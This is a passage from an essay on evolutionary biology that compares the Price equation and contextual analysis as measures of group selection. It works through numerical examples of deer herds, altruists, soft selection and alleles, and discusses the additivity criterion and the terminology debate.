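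Eldakar and Gallup chose contextual analysis because the Price equation can count a by-product of individual selection as group selection. That is a sound reason in general, but in their experiment the by-product opposed the group effect. Aggression benefited individual males, so individual selection alone would have made the aggressive pools fitter, when in fact they were much less fit. The Price equation's between-group term would have been negative, like the group effect, but closer to zero. As with the altruists, the equation would have understated a real group effect.

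The 30 males provide weaker evidence than 30 independent observations would, because the average aggression of a pool took only six values and males in the same pool shared its output. Bourrat criticises classical contextual analysis for treating individuals as independent observations and recommends hierarchical models, which allow for similarities among members of the same group. The p-value of 0.015 for the pool average is therefore probably too small. However, a separate comparison of the pools also found significantly lower output in the aggressive ones (p < 0.002), so the regression is not the only evidence for a group effect.

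Contextual analysis has also been used in the wild, even without clear groups. Goodnight describes a 1995 study by Stevens and colleagues of jewelweed, which grows in continuous stands. Plants more than 0.25 metres away had little influence on a plant's fitness, so they treated the plants within that distance as its group. For the number of open flowers, only the plant's own size mattered. For closed flowers, which pollinate themselves, larger plants did better, but plants with larger neighbours did worse by roughly the same amount.

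Marín, Clark and colleagues, in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, found 25 studies that applied contextual analysis to natural populations, and extracted coefficients from 19. The species included plants, chipmunks and humans. Individual and group selection sometimes acted in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions, and either could be stronger. Marín and colleagues expect that studies that find no group selection are less likely to be published, so their sample probably exaggerates how common group effects are. But the varied results suggest that one cannot infer β2 from the effect of an individual's own trait.

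In wild populations, a nonzero β2 is also harder to interpret than in an experiment, because nobody has assigned the individuals to their groups. If herds of fast deer happened to live where there were fewer predators, a deer of a given speed would survive better in a fast herd, and β2 would be positive even though the other deer's speed did not affect its survival. Heisler and Damuth themselves warned, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that contextual analysis "alone cannot demonstrate causal relationships". Okasha likewise treats a nonzero β2 as necessary but not sufficient for group selection. Even without a hidden cause, β2 can differ from zero when fitness depends only on an individual's own trait but the relationship is not linear.

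## What changes when individual selection is non-additive?

Contextual analysis uses a regression in which every extra unit of an individual's own trait has the same effect on its fitness. Many traits don't work this way. For example, a deer that already outruns every local predator gains little from more speed, while the same improvement could save a deer that is barely fast enough. If fitness follows a curve, or depends on a combination of an individual's traits, the regression can show a group effect even when fitness depends only on the individual's own traits.

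### Three meanings of "additive"

Biologists call such selection non-additive, but writers on group selection use "additive" for three different properties.

An individual's fitness may be additive in its own trait, meaning that fitness is a straight-line function of the trait, w = a + bz. The by-product for Williams's deer was calculated on this assumption.

A group's fitness is additive in its composition if replacing a member of one type with a member of another changes the group's total offspring by the same amount, whoever the other members are. This is true of the groups of altruists. An altruist gives up 2 offspring and adds 16 to the rest of its group, so replacing a non-altruist with an altruist always adds 14 to the total.

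Finally, the contributions of the individual's trait and of its group may add together, as β1z and β2Z do in contextual analysis. This also holds for the altruists, who have 6 fewer offspring than the non-altruists in every group. It would not hold if, for example, speed helped a deer only in herds fast enough to stay together. The advantage of being fast would then differ from herd to herd, and no single β1 could describe it.

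If an individual's fitness depends linearly on its own trait and on nothing else, group fitness is additive too. But additive group fitness does not imply that fitness depends only on individual traits. The altruists' groups have additive fitness even though each member's fitness depends on the others.

### Fitness that follows a curve

Suppose that an individual with trait z can expect z² offspring, whatever group it is in. Individuals with traits 0, 1 and 2 then have 0, 1 and 4 offspring. The average fitness of a group is the average of its members' squared traits. Since a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, this gives

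W = Z² + variance of the trait within the group

where W is now the average number of offspring, without division by the population mean. A group's fitness therefore depends on how spread out its members are, as well as on their average. The groups (1, 1) and (0, 2) both have an average trait of 1, but their members average 1 and 2 offspring respectively. The curve gets steeper as z increases, so a member above the average gains more than a member equally far below it loses. With a curve that flattens out, spread would lower group fitness instead. An observer who had only the group averages might conclude that diversity is good for groups, although no individual benefits from being with others who differ from it.

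Both ways of dividing up selection can mislead here. Consider three groups of two:

| Group | Offspring | Average trait | Variance within group | Average offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The covariance between number of offspring and trait over all six individuals is 1.639. (Dividing it by the average of 2.17 offspring gives the change in the average trait, 0.756, but doesn't affect the shares.) The Price equation splits this covariance into a between-group term of 0.889 and a within-group term of 0.75, so 54% of the change counts as group selection. If fitness had risen in a straight line with the trait, the share would have been 48%, the proportion of the trait variance that lies between these groups. The curve therefore increased the by-product only slightly.

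Contextual analysis uses the slope of offspring number on the trait, both within groups and between them. In the group (0, 1), one extra unit of the trait goes with 1 more offspring, a slope of 1. In the group (0, 2), two extra units go with 4 more, a slope of 2. The group (2, 2) has no slope because its members are identical. The pooled within-group slope weights each group by its trait variance, so β1 is (0.25 × 1 + 1 × 2)/1.25 = 1.8. The best line through the three group averages has a slope of about 2.29, and β2 is the difference between the two slopes, about 0.49. Multiplying β2 by the variance of the group averages, 0.389, gives 0.189, so contextual analysis attributes 12% of the change to group selection. About a fifth of the by-product therefore remains.

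The true group effect is zero, because individuals with the same trait have the same number of offspring whichever group they are in. Those with trait 2 have 4 offspring in both of the groups where they occur, and those with trait 0 have none in either of theirs. The regression gives a nonzero estimate because it fits straight lines to different parts of one curve. The group (2, 2) lies on the steepest part and raises the slope between groups, but its members are alike, so it contributes nothing to the slope within groups. Contextual analysis treats the difference between the two slopes as a group effect.

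Heisler and Damuth describe the coefficient of a group trait as its ability to account for variation in fitness *beyond* what the members' own phenotypes can. In this example the phenotypes can account for all of the variation, but a straight line captures only part of it, and the group average accounts for some of the rest. Adding z² to the regression corrects this. The coefficient of z² is then 1, and β1 and β2 are both zero.

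The squared term would have worked even if the true rule had not been a square, because with only three trait values, some curve of the form a + bz + cz² always passes through all three points. A trait with more values may need more terms. If many individuals share each value, an investigator can instead treat each value as a separate category and estimate its average fitness from the data.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. With a thousand copies of each of the three groups, β2 would still be 0.49. The usual significance test would make the nonexistent group effect look more certain, because it assumes that the regression has the right form.

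### When the curve produces a false group effect

A curve doesn't always mislead contextual analysis. The result also depends on who is grouped with whom. In each of the following populations, individuals again have z² offspring and membership makes no difference:

| Groups | Variance in trait between groups | Price equation: share due to groups | Contextual analysis: share due to groups | β2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
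| (0, 1), (0, 2), (2, 2) | 48% | 54% | 12% | 0.49 |
| (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) | 73% | 73% | 0% | 0 |
| (0, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) | 48% | 42% | −12% | −0.49 |

In the last row the uniform group is at the flat end of the curve, so β2 has the same size as in the first row but the opposite sign. A false group effect can therefore make a trait look either beneficial or harmful to groups. It could also hide a real effect. If every member of a group in the last row gained 0.49 offspring for each unit of the group average, β2 would be about zero.

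In the middle row, the groups are equally spread out and their averages are evenly spaced, so the errors cancel and β2 is correctly zero. But because of the curve, the slopes inside the three groups are 1, 3 and 5, as if an individual's own trait were more valuable in a group with a higher average. Bauer and Cai (2009), in *Consequences of Unmodeled Nonlinear Effects in Multilevel Models*, demonstrate this problem for regressions in which the effect of an individual variable can differ between groups. If the true relation is curved and the model leaves the curve out, both the variation in slopes and its apparent dependence on a group variable may be entirely spurious. So a curve in individual fitness can also make individual and group contributions look non-additive.

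When groups form at random in a large population, an individual's trait is independent of its neighbours' traits, so the neighbours' average cannot account for the part of the curve that the straight line misses. The neighbour coefficient β4 is then zero, and so is β2, which means contextual analysis detects no group selection. In randomly formed groups of n, however, the between-group term of the Price equation still contains, on average, 1/n of the change due to individual selection, whatever the shape of the curve.

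Contextual analysis loses this protection when groups do not form at random, and Eldakar and Gallup sorted their water striders into groups by aggression. If males with intermediate aggression had high fitness partly because of their own behaviour, the regression could have misestimated the group effect. Adding the square of each male's own aggression to the regression would check for this. The estimated group effect might change in size, but it would probably remain, since harassment can reduce the number of eggs on which all the males in a pool depend.

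### Why two types hide the problem

None of this can happen if the trait takes only two values and fitness depends on nothing else. A graph of fitness against the trait then has two points, and a straight line always passes through both. When the values are 0 and 1, z² equals z, so adding it to the regression changes nothing. Any rule that gives each type a fixed fitness is therefore linear, and contextual analysis correctly finds that β2 is zero.

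With only two types, 0 and 1, a group's average trait value also determines its variance. If a share Z of the members have trait 1, the variance is Z(1 − Z), so groups with the same average also have the same variance, unlike the groups (1, 1) and (0, 2).

Models of altruism usually have two types of individual, and much of the argument about group selection has used such models. Contextual analysis can give the right answer in every two-type model without group effects and still give the wrong answer for traits that vary by degrees, such as height, running speed or aggression.

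### Traits that nobody measured

A second, unmeasured trait can mislead contextual analysis even when the measured one has only two values. Suppose a deer escapes predators only if it has both speed and stamina. A deer with both can expect 3 offspring, and any other deer can expect 1, regardless of its herd. A biologist records speed but not stamina in two herds of four:

| | First herd | Second herd |
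|---|---|---|
| Fast, with stamina | 2 | 0 |
| Fast, without stamina | 1 | 1 |
| Slow, with stamina | 0 | 1 |
| Slow, without stamina | 1 | 2 |
| Average offspring | 2 | 1 |

If we count only speed, the herds are the same groups as before, (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). Moving a deer to the other herd would not change its fitness. But fast deer average 2.33 offspring in the first herd, and the one fast deer in the second has only 1, so it looks to the biologist as if speed raises fitness more among other fast deer. In units of offspring, β1 is 0.67 and β2 is 1.33, and contextual analysis attributes a third of the change in speed to group selection. The Price equation attributes half.

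Adding stamina to the regression as a separate trait does not remove the error. β2 falls only to 0.98, because the regression still only sums the separate effects of speed and stamina. β2 becomes zero once the regression also includes the product of the two traits, which is 1 for deer that have both and 0 for all others.

The error arises because deer with the same recorded trait have different unrecorded traits in different herds. If stamina had been equally common among the fast deer of both herds, leaving it out would have caused no error. The error can also arise when the traits don't work in combination. If stamina increased offspring number independently of speed and was more common in fast herds, β2 would again be positive. Non-additivity makes the problem harder to correct because the investigator has to find the right combination as well as the right traits.

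Social scientists faced this difficulty before biologists borrowed the method. They regularly find contextual effects, their counterpart to β2, but the textbook *Hierarchical Linear Models* warns that these may reflect variables missing from the model. Such effects can also arise when researchers measure the individual variable badly.

In the early 1970s, sociologists argued about how seriously to take these effects. Farkas (1974), in *Specification, Residuals and Contextual Effects*, treated the controversy as a question of specification, meaning whether a regression contains the right variables in the right form. He rejected ad hoc calculations of how much variance is "due to" a context and recommended studying the residuals, where unexpected patterns may show up. He concluded that contextual effects are weak but cannot be dismissed. Robert Hauser replied in the same issue with *Contextual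 Analysis Revisited* (1974).

Residuals reveal the problem in the squared-fitness example. The regression predicts 1.54 offspring for the individual with trait 1, which has only 1, and on average slightly too few for individuals with traits 0 and 2. Errors in one direction in the middle and the other at both ends are a typical sign of a curve. Residuals are less useful for the deer. They would show that some fast deer do much better than others in the same herd, but not that stamina is the reason. Farkas's advice therefore works better for a trait that the investigator measured but entered in the wrong form than for one that nobody measured.

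### The additivity criterion

Some philosophers have tried to use additivity to decide at which level selection acts. William Wimsatt proposed that a unit of selection is any entity with heritable, context-independent variation in fitness that does not also appear as context-independent variation at a lower level. Lloyd (1986), in *Evaluation of Evidence in Group Selection Debates*, restated this statistically. In her version, groups are units of selection if the variance in fitness among groups has an additive component that doesn't appear as an additive component among individuals or at any other lower level. She called the approach the additivity criterion.

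According to a theorem in genetics by the statistician R. A. Fisher, the additive part of the variance in fitness determines the rate of evolution. Wimsatt inferred from this that we should look for the entities on which selection acts at the level where additive variance appears.

When fitness is the square of the trait, "additive" and "context-independent" are different properties, although they are equivalent in Lloyd's version. An individual with trait 2 has 4 offspring in any group, so its fitness does not depend on context, but fitness is not a linear function of the trait. If we measure additivity on the trait's numerical scale, part of the variance among individuals is non-additive, and the criterion can go wrong in the same way as contextual analysis. The problem disappears if we treat 0, 1 and 2 as three separate types, each with its own fitness. Wimsatt's original wording seems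 safer here because it depends directly on whether the same individual would do equally well elsewhere.

Okasha states the criterion differently: if all the variance in fitness at some level is additive, there is no selection at that level, and all selection must be at lower levels. He takes additivity to mean that the proportions of different types in the groups explain all the differences in group fitness. In *A Critical Review of Philosophical Work on the Units of Selection Problem* (1994), Sober and Wilson objected that a simple model of altruism is a counterexample. A group's fitness can rise linearly with its share of altruists, as in the example where each altruist adds 14 offspring. All the variance in group fitness is then additive, yet there is group selection according to both the Price equation and contextual analysis.

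This objection succeeds against the criterion as Okasha states it, but it is less clear whether it also refutes Lloyd's 1986 version. Lloyd says that when individuals benefit from a high group average, fitness would be additive among groups and non-additive among individuals, so the criterion would correctly identify group selection. The altruists appear to fit that description. Okasha's version concerns whether group fitness is a sum over the types of members in the group, while Lloyd's also concerns whether individual fitness is additive without reference to the group.

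Okasha separates two claims that follow from his version of the criterion, and checks each against both approaches to group selection:

| Claim | Price equation | Contextual analysis |
|---|---|---|
| (I) If there is group selection, some variance in group fitness is non-additive | False | False |
| (II) If there is no group selection, all variance in group fitness is additive | False | True |

The altruist example refutes the first claim on both approaches. Another of Okasha's examples shows how little we can infer from additive group fitness. It treats an organism with two copies of a gene as a group of two alleles. Suppose organisms with the pairs AA, AB and BB pass on a total of 16, 12 and 8 copies, so that replacing a B with an A always adds 4. If AB organisms pass on 8 copies of A and 4 of B, each A leaves 8 copies and each B leaves 4, whatever its partner. But if AB organisms pass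 on 6 of each, as in normal inheritance, an A leaves 8 copies when paired with another A and only 6 when paired with a B. The organisms' totals are additive in both cases, but an allele's success depends on its partner only in the second.

The second claim fails for the Price equation. Suppose individuals of types A and S live in pairs, and each member of a mixed pair has 2 offspring while each member of a uniform pair has 1. If AA and SS pairs are equally common, group fitness is uncorrelated with the share of A, so the between-group term is zero. By the Price equation there is then no group selection, even though the variance in group fitness is not additive.

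Okasha argues that the second claim holds for contextual analysis. On this approach, the absence of group selection means that an individual's fitness depends only on its own type. An A's fitness is then the same in every group, and so is an S's. Replacing an S with an A therefore always changes the group's total output by the same amount, the fitness of an A minus the fitness of an S, so group fitness is a linear function of the number of As.

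The argument requires exactly two types, because then the number of As determines both a group's composition and its average trait. With three or more types, groups with the same average trait can differ in composition. Under squared fitness, a group's output is still the sum of what its members produce, with 1 offspring for each member with trait 1 and 4 for each with trait 2. The second claim therefore still holds if additivity means that the numbers of each type explain group fitness, but it fails if additivity means that group fitness is a linear function of the average trait. For example, the groups (1, 1) and (0, 2) have the same average trait, but the first produces 2 offspring and the second produces 4.

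The argument also depends on "no group selection" meaning that groups have no effect on individual fitness, which is not quite the same as β2 being zero. In the population where mixed pairs do best, each individual's fitness depends on its partner, yet β2 is also zero because members of the same pair are equally fit and the pairs' average fitness has no upward or downward trend. If β2 = 0 defined the absence of group selection, the second claim would fail even for two types.

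Part of the additivity criterion still holds. If the types of members include every individual trait that matters for fitness, and group fitness is not a sum over those types, then some individuals' fitness must depend on their group. A biologist who classified the deer only as fast or slow would not have met the first condition.

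## Is the by-product a false positive or group selection under another definition?

Better data can correct the errors that curves and unmeasured traits cause in contextual analysis, but it would not settle the dispute about the by-product, b · Var(Z), because the two sides agree on the facts. Both accept that each of Williams's deer would be just as fit in any other herd, and both calculate the same between-group term. Critics call the term a false positive because it indicates group selection where groups make no difference to fitness. Defenders of the Price reading answer that herds with more fast deer do produce more offspring, and that this is what they mean by group selection.

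### The charge of overcounting

The Price equation counts nothing twice, since its two terms always add up to the right total, but the critics object that it assigns too much of that total to groups. In the population of eight individuals, the share of the change counted as group selection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending only on who lived with whom.

Okasha reports that Heisler and Damuth thought most biologists would deny that such a population undergoes group selection, because one can predict its evolution without referring to groups. Nunney had stressed the same problem two years earlier.

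One can also predict the spread of altruism without mentioning groups. In the population of ten, altruists averaged 10.6 offspring and non-altruists 9.4, which is enough to show that the share of altruists will rise to 53%. But these averages hold only for that arrangement of groups. If equal numbers of the two types formed many groups of five at random, altruists would average 9 offspring and non-altruists 11, and the share of altruists would fall to 45%. A fast deer can expect 3 offspring and a slow one 1 in any arrangement. So the argument should be that predictions about the deer stay correct however one regroups them.

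Okasha also argues that the cases that motivated the concept of group selection all involve group effects. Biologists have used the concept mainly to explain altruism, and an altruist by definition raises the fitness of others in its group. Okasha grants that group selection can also favour traits that benefit the individual. He objects only to a definition that allows group selection when groups have no effect on anyone's fitness.

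This second argument seems weaker to me than the first. It shows why people cared about group selection, but Price, Hamilton and Wade are part of the same history, and they used the term for the between-group covariance. The argument from prediction doesn't depend on how anyone has used the term.

### Selection as variation in fitness at a level

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that selection at any level requires variation in fitness at that level. Okasha calls this principle "virtually axiomatic". If every herd did equally well, it is hard to see how selection between herds could favour one kind over another. The Price reading goes further by treating an association between group fitness and a group trait as sufficient for group selection, not just necessary.

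Gardner (2015) states this view carefully in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*. He describes any selection process by four elements: the units selection acts on, the set of units it acts among, the character it changes, and the measure of a unit's success. In ordinary natural selection, the units are individual organisms in a population, the character is the heritable part of a trait, and success is relative fitness. In group selection, the units are groups in a population of groups, and both the character and success are averages over a group's members. In each case, selection is the covariance between character and success.

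The Price reading is attractive because it therefore applies the same standard to groups as to individuals. When deep-rooted trees survive drought and also happen to be tall, the covariance of height and fitness is the change in height due to selection, even though height doesn't help them survive. If biologists accept this for trees, they need a reason to reject it for herds.

Okasha replies that biologists who want to know why a trait changed already use regression to remove the side effects of selection on correlated traits, and that contextual analysis extends this practice to group averages. If we treat the levels alike, we therefore get two quantities at each level, one for selection *of* a trait and one that comes closer to selection *for* it. The between-group term measures selection *of* fast herds.

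Goodnight criticised Gardner's theory partly because it can count selection on non-social traits as group selection. Gardner's reply, *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection*, discusses a case almost identical to the deer. Some individuals have better eyesight than others, and by chance some groups contain more of them, so part of the selection for good eyesight is between groups. Gardner calls this result "desirable". In his view, the Price partition was never meant to separate social from non-social traits; kin selection theory does that by distinguishing direct from indirect effects on fitness.

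Gardner also denies that the within-group term measures individual selection. In his 2015 theory he avoids the phrase "individual selection" because it could mean either selection within groups or natural selection as a whole. He holds that natural selection as a whole, both within and between groups, adapts individuals. This answers one objection to the Price reading. The within-group term is zero in Sober's two herds of zebras, but on Gardner's account selection may still be adapting individual zebras. The objection still applies to anyone who follows Hamilton in treating the within-group term as individual selection.

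In his later defence of the Price equation, Gardner also addresses the argument from altruism. He thinks it is a misconception that group selection is something extra, to be invoked only for special cases such as altruism. The between-group term is part of total natural selection, not an addition to it. Williams's argument that one should not invoke group selection when individual selection suffices then no longer applies, because the term is not a rival hypothesis. But if the term is only a portion of a change that individual advantage already explains, finding it does not explain that change any further.

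### Group selection and group adaptation

Gardner does think the partition helps explain something else, the adaptation of groups. He argues that selection between groups produces group adaptations, while selection within groups undermines them. This idea builds on his 2009 work with Alan Grafen, in which they concluded that a group will look designed to maximise its own fitness only when there is no selection within it, for example because its members are clones.

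A group can therefore be a unit of selection without being a unit of adaptation. Most herds with a positive between-group term would not count as adapted units on Gardner's account, because selection also acts within them. So he is not committed to the view Williams attacked, that a herd of fast deer is itself an adaptation.

Gardner accepts that if a group's members are clones, good eyesight can be described as an adaptation of either the individual or the group. He compares this to a white blood cell engulfing a bacterium, which can be seen as serving the interests of the cell or of the whole animal. When the interests of individual and group coincide, he considers it "empirically vacuous" to debate which of them selection has optimised. By the same reasoning, speed in Sober's uniform herds of zebras could be an adaptation of either the individual or the herd.

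Gardner is right that both descriptions predict the same optimum, but the cases can still differ in what would happen if the groups changed. If the two herds of zebras mixed, speed would spread as before, but if groups of altruists mixed with groups of non-altruists, altruism might begin to decline. The debate over which kind of case one has therefore has empirical content.

The deer example also fits badly with the idea that selection within groups undermines the groups. In the groups (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), selection raises the average trait value from 0.5 to 0.75. If the trait remains as useful as before, average output then rises from 2 to 2.5 offspring per member. Three quarters of this improvement comes from selection within groups. Gardner could answer that adapted groups need protection from other traits that might benefit individuals at the group's expense. That is a good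 reason to study selection within groups in general, but it doesn't show that the between-group part of the selection on speed has any special role in making herds productive.

In *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, Okasha and Paternotte (2012) accept the aim of Gardner and Grafen's theory, which is to make group adaptation precise, but find it unclear how the theory relates to Williams's distinction between a group adaptation and a fortuitous group benefit. They also show that contextual analysis can supply a formal definition of group adaptation, so an interest in group adaptation is not by itself a reason to prefer the Price reading.

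### Description and cause

One could defend the between-group term as a description that makes no claim about causes. Frank (2012) comes close to this when he calls the Price equation a mathematical equivalence and grants that one could divide the total change in other ways. But he also describes the selection part as "caused by selection", because it arises directly from ancestors' unequal contributions to the next generation. *The Price Equation Program* (Frank 2018) extends this wording to levels of selection, with one term for change caused by selection between groups and another for change caused by selection within them.

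Fast herds do contribute more offspring, which raises the average speed, so the wording is harmless in one sense. But it can easily lead readers to conclude, falsely, that living in a fast herd helps a deer.

Gardner doesn't accept every covariance as selection either. If a useless gene is common among individuals that are in good condition for non-genetic reasons, it will spread, but he excludes this "class effect" from natural selection. He can consistently keep the eyesight case, since better eyesight does raise fitness and the only question is how to divide the resulting change. But because he already excludes some misleading associations based on how they arose, he can't object in principle when critics want to exclude another.

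Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, uses a model that shows more clearly when grouping matters. An individual's competitiveness is x and the average in its group is y. Its fitness is

w = (x/y) · (1 − y)

The first factor is its success against its groupmates, which rises with x. The second is the success of its group against other groups, which falls as the members become more competitive. To find out whether selection favours more competitiveness, Frank adds two effects:

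dw/dx = ∂w/∂x + r · ∂w/∂y

Selection on the trait has two parts, the effect of the individual's own trait on fitness and the effect of the group average on fitness multiplied by r. Here r measures how much the group average rises with the individual's trait. In this model selection favours a competitiveness of 1 − r, so individuals become less competitive as r increases.

Frank shows that r is also the share of the trait's variance that is between groups. A supporter of kin selection would interpret r as relatedness, and Frank concludes that in this model the two accounts "just use different words to say the same thing".

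This conclusion does not carry over to the by-product, because Frank's model includes a group effect. For the deer, fitness depends on x alone, so ∂w/∂y is zero and r drops out of the equation. Selection favours speed by the same amount whether r is 0 or 1. The Price reading attributes a share r of the resulting change to group selection, so r affects only how that change is divided up, whereas in Frank's model it helps to determine what evolves.

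### Equally productive groups

Contextual analysis has an awkward case of its own. Under soft selection all groups are equally productive, but their members compete for shares of the output. Okasha imagines fifty organisms in five groups of ten. Each group produces 20 offspring, and large organisms get more of them than small ones do:

| Group | Large and small members | Offspring per large member | Offspring per small member | Share of small organisms, before and after |
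|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 1 | 2.22 | 0 | 10%, 0% |
| 2 | 8 and 2 | 2.50 | 0 | 20%, 0% |
| 3 | 5 and 5 | 3 | 1 | 50%, 25% |
| 4 | 2 and 8 | 5 | 1.25 | 80%, 50% |
| 5 | 1 and 9 | 6 | 1.56 | 90%, 70% |

Let z be 1 for small organisms and 0 for large ones. The mean of z, which is the share of small organisms, falls from 0.50 to 0.29. Since all groups have the same output, the between-group term is zero, and the Price partition attributes the whole change of −0.21 to selection within groups. Contextual analysis attributes −0.35 to individual selection and +0.14 to group selection, even though no group has a higher output than any other.

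The +0.14 is β2 multiplied by the variance of the group averages, which is 0.10. The average variance within groups is 0.15, so β1, the slope within groups, is −0.21/0.15, or −1.4. The slope between groups is zero, and β2 is that slope minus β1, or +1.4. If small organisms had the same disadvantage in every group and nothing else mattered, groups with many of them would produce less, and the by-product would be −0.14. Because the groups produce the same amount, contextual analysis counts the +0.14 that cancels the by-product as group selection in favour of being small.

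The group effect is real, because every organism does better among small competitors. A large organism has an expected 2.22 offspring in the first group and 6 in the last. But calling this group selection conflicts with Lewontin's principle. Gardner argues that contextual analysis captures the adaptation of individuals to their groups, and that only the Price approach deals with the differential success of groups themselves.

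Okasha calls the case "tricky" and sees merit on both sides, but on balance he favours contextual analysis. He restricts Lewontin's principle to MLS2, where group fitness is the number of offspring groups. Selection between groups there requires some groups to leave more offspring groups than others. In MLS1, group fitness is an average over individuals, and Okasha thinks the dispute is about whether selection between groups requires that average to vary.

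Gardner would reject this solution. He measures a group's success by its expected long-term genetic contribution to future generations, and argues that counting its offspring individuals gives the same result as counting its offspring groups. If so, the principle cannot hold for one count and fail for the other. Earnshaw (2015), in *Group selection and contextual analysis*, keeps the distinction and argues that the Price approach suits MLS2 but not MLS1. He also argues that Okasha's problem cases for contextual analysis can be resolved, though some have no determinate answer to how much of the selection was group selection. He suggests that selection may not divide into levels at all when the effects of individual and group traits interact.

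Okasha's table contains such an interaction. Being large adds 2 offspring in the third group and about 4.4 in the fifth, so no single β1 describes the advantage of size. The figures −0.35 and +0.14 correctly summarize a regression, but I would not read them as the strengths of two separate forces.

Soft selection is a serious problem for the view that a group effect is *sufficient* for group selection, but on the group-effect reading it need only be *necessary*. One can consistently say that the deer undergo no group selection because their herds don't affect fitness, and that Okasha's five groups undergo none because they are equally productive. So Okasha's example counts against β2 · Var(Z) as a measure of group selection, but it doesn't show that the by-product is group selection.

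### Genes inside organisms

A second case against contextual analysis comes from applying it one level down, with organisms as the groups and the alleles inside them as the members. Philosophers call this kind of move "frameshifting". Okasha again uses the organisms AA, AB and BB, which pass on 16, 12 and 8 allele copies. When AB organisms favour A by 8 to 4, each A leaves 8 copies and each B leaves 4, whichever allele it is paired with.

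Suppose A and B are equally common and pair at random. The share of A then rises from one half to two thirds. The Price partition attributes half of this change to selection between organisms and half to unequal inheritance within AB organisms, which seems sensible. In contextual analysis, β2 is zero, so the whole change counts as selection between genes. But it seems odd to deny that selection acts between AA and BB organisms when AA organisms pass on twice as many copies.

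Contextual analysis can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose all three kinds of organism pass on 12 copies, and AB organisms again favour A by 8 to 4. Most biologists would say that all the selection is between genes, because the organisms are equally fit. But an A leaves 8 copies when paired with a B and 6 when paired with another A, so β2 is not zero and contextual analysis finds selection between organisms. This is another case of soft selection, in which the organisms are the groups.

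Okasha gives two replies. One is that his first example depends on a coincidence. An A does equally well in both kinds of organism only because the bias in inheritance exactly matches the difference in output between AA and BB organisms, which is unrelated to it. With normal inheritance, both methods would attribute the whole change to organisms.

Okasha's other reply is that group fitness derives from the fitness of individual organisms, whereas gene fitness derives from the fitness of the organism carrying the genes. In MLS1, individuals survive and reproduce, and a group's fitness is just their average. We credit genes with copies because the organism reproduces. It is therefore an interesting question whether a group affects its members' fitness, but not whether an organism affects its genes' success. He concludes that one should not push the analogy between the two levels too far.

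These replies are reasonable, but they give up some generality. The Price approach works the same way at both levels, while contextual analysis needs a biological reason to be applied at one and not the other. The gene example also shows that β2 can be zero even when the higher level matters. The deer example stipulates that only individual traits cause fitness, so the absence of a group effect there doesn't depend on the value of β2. The gene example is therefore an objection to a statistical test, and the charge of overcounting doesn't depend on that test.

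### Groups defined by interaction

The Price partition gives the expected answer for the deer if groups are defined as Sober and Wilson's trait groups. A trait group contains only organisms that affect one another's fitness through the trait in question. Okasha calls the Price partition combined with this definition the "modified covariance approach". A deer's speed doesn't affect the fitness of other deer, so the deer have no trait groups for speed and there is no group selection. Under soft selection there are trait groups, but they are equally fit, so there is no group selection in that case either.

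Sober and Wilson's position is not entirely clear. In a footnote to their 1998 book they call contextual analysis superior, but they told Okasha that soft selection involves no group selection, which is what the Price approach implies.

The drawback is the jump already noted for groups that have a very slight effect on fitness. In general terms, suppose

w = a + bz + cZ

where c is the size of the group effect. If c is zero, there are no trait groups and the group term is zero. If c has any other value, the group term is (b + c) · Var(Z). As c shrinks towards zero, this term approaches the full by-product, b · Var(Z), and then drops to nothing when c reaches zero. For the groups (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), b is 1 and Var(Z) is 0.0625:

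| Group effect, c | Group term with trait groups | Group part in contextual analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.063125 | 0.000625 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.061875 | −0.000625 |

The last row is perhaps more troubling. Fast companions are now slightly *harmful*, say because they eat more of the grass. This harm is enough to make the herds trait groups, so the rule yields a large amount of group selection for speed, even though the only effect herds have on their members is that fast companions lower their fitness.

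A defender of trait groups could say that the rule determines whether groups exist, not how much they matter. On this view, interaction makes a herd a real unit, and we may then count all the differences in output between such units. This is coherent, but it makes the size of the term a very poor measure of the interaction's importance.

Okasha argues that we define groups by interaction because we care whether an organism's fitness depends on others. It would then be natural to ask how much of the change comes from that dependence, which contextual analysis addresses. If we instead count every difference in group output as group selection, we have little reason to define groups by interaction rather than, say, by location.

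Keeping both requirements and taking the amount from contextual analysis would also fail to remove the jump. It would only move the jump from the deer case to Okasha's soft selection example. Among the deer, the amount would rise smoothly from zero as a group effect appeared. In Okasha's example, it would be zero while the five groups were equally productive, but about 0.14 as soon as their output depended even slightly on how many small members they had.

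### Words and explanations

When fitness is w = a + bz + cZ, the Price reading measures group selection by (b + c) · Var(Z), which is zero when the group effect exactly cancels the individual advantage, as in soft selection. Contextual analysis leaves out the by-product, b · Var(Z), and measures group selection by c · Var(Z). Anyone who knows b and Var(Z) can convert one amount into the other, so which of them to call "group selection" is a question about words.

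Some critics would not call either term of the Price equation "group selection". *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory*, published in 2017, calls the label "questionable terminology", because the equation only describes what happened to individual organisms over one generation. Okasha admits that no argument could be decisive, since either side can stipulate what it means by "group selection". But he denies that the issue is merely terminological, because some concepts are more useful than others for describing the world.

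In *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) conclude that the disagreement has lasted partly because authors often use similar terms to answer different questions. Two examples, from a list they borrow from Lloyd, are which entities have traits associated with differences in success and at which level adaptations exist. Of the 94 studies of group and multilevel selection they reviewed, 68 discussed whether competing models, such as those of kin and group selection, are equivalent. Twelve affirmed equivalence without qualification, three rejected it, and 53 took a qualified position, for instance that two models can agree mathematically but differ as explanations. One author did all the coding, so the exact numbers depend on one person's judgement.

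The by-product raises at least three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether herds with more fast deer produce more offspring. They do, and the between-group term correctly measures how much this adds to the change in speed. The second is whether speed is an adaptation of the herd. A positive between-group term cannot establish that, even on Gardner's account, which also requires that there be no selection within herds. The third is whether speed spread because of an effect that herds had on their members. It did not, and that answer is the same under any definition of group selection.

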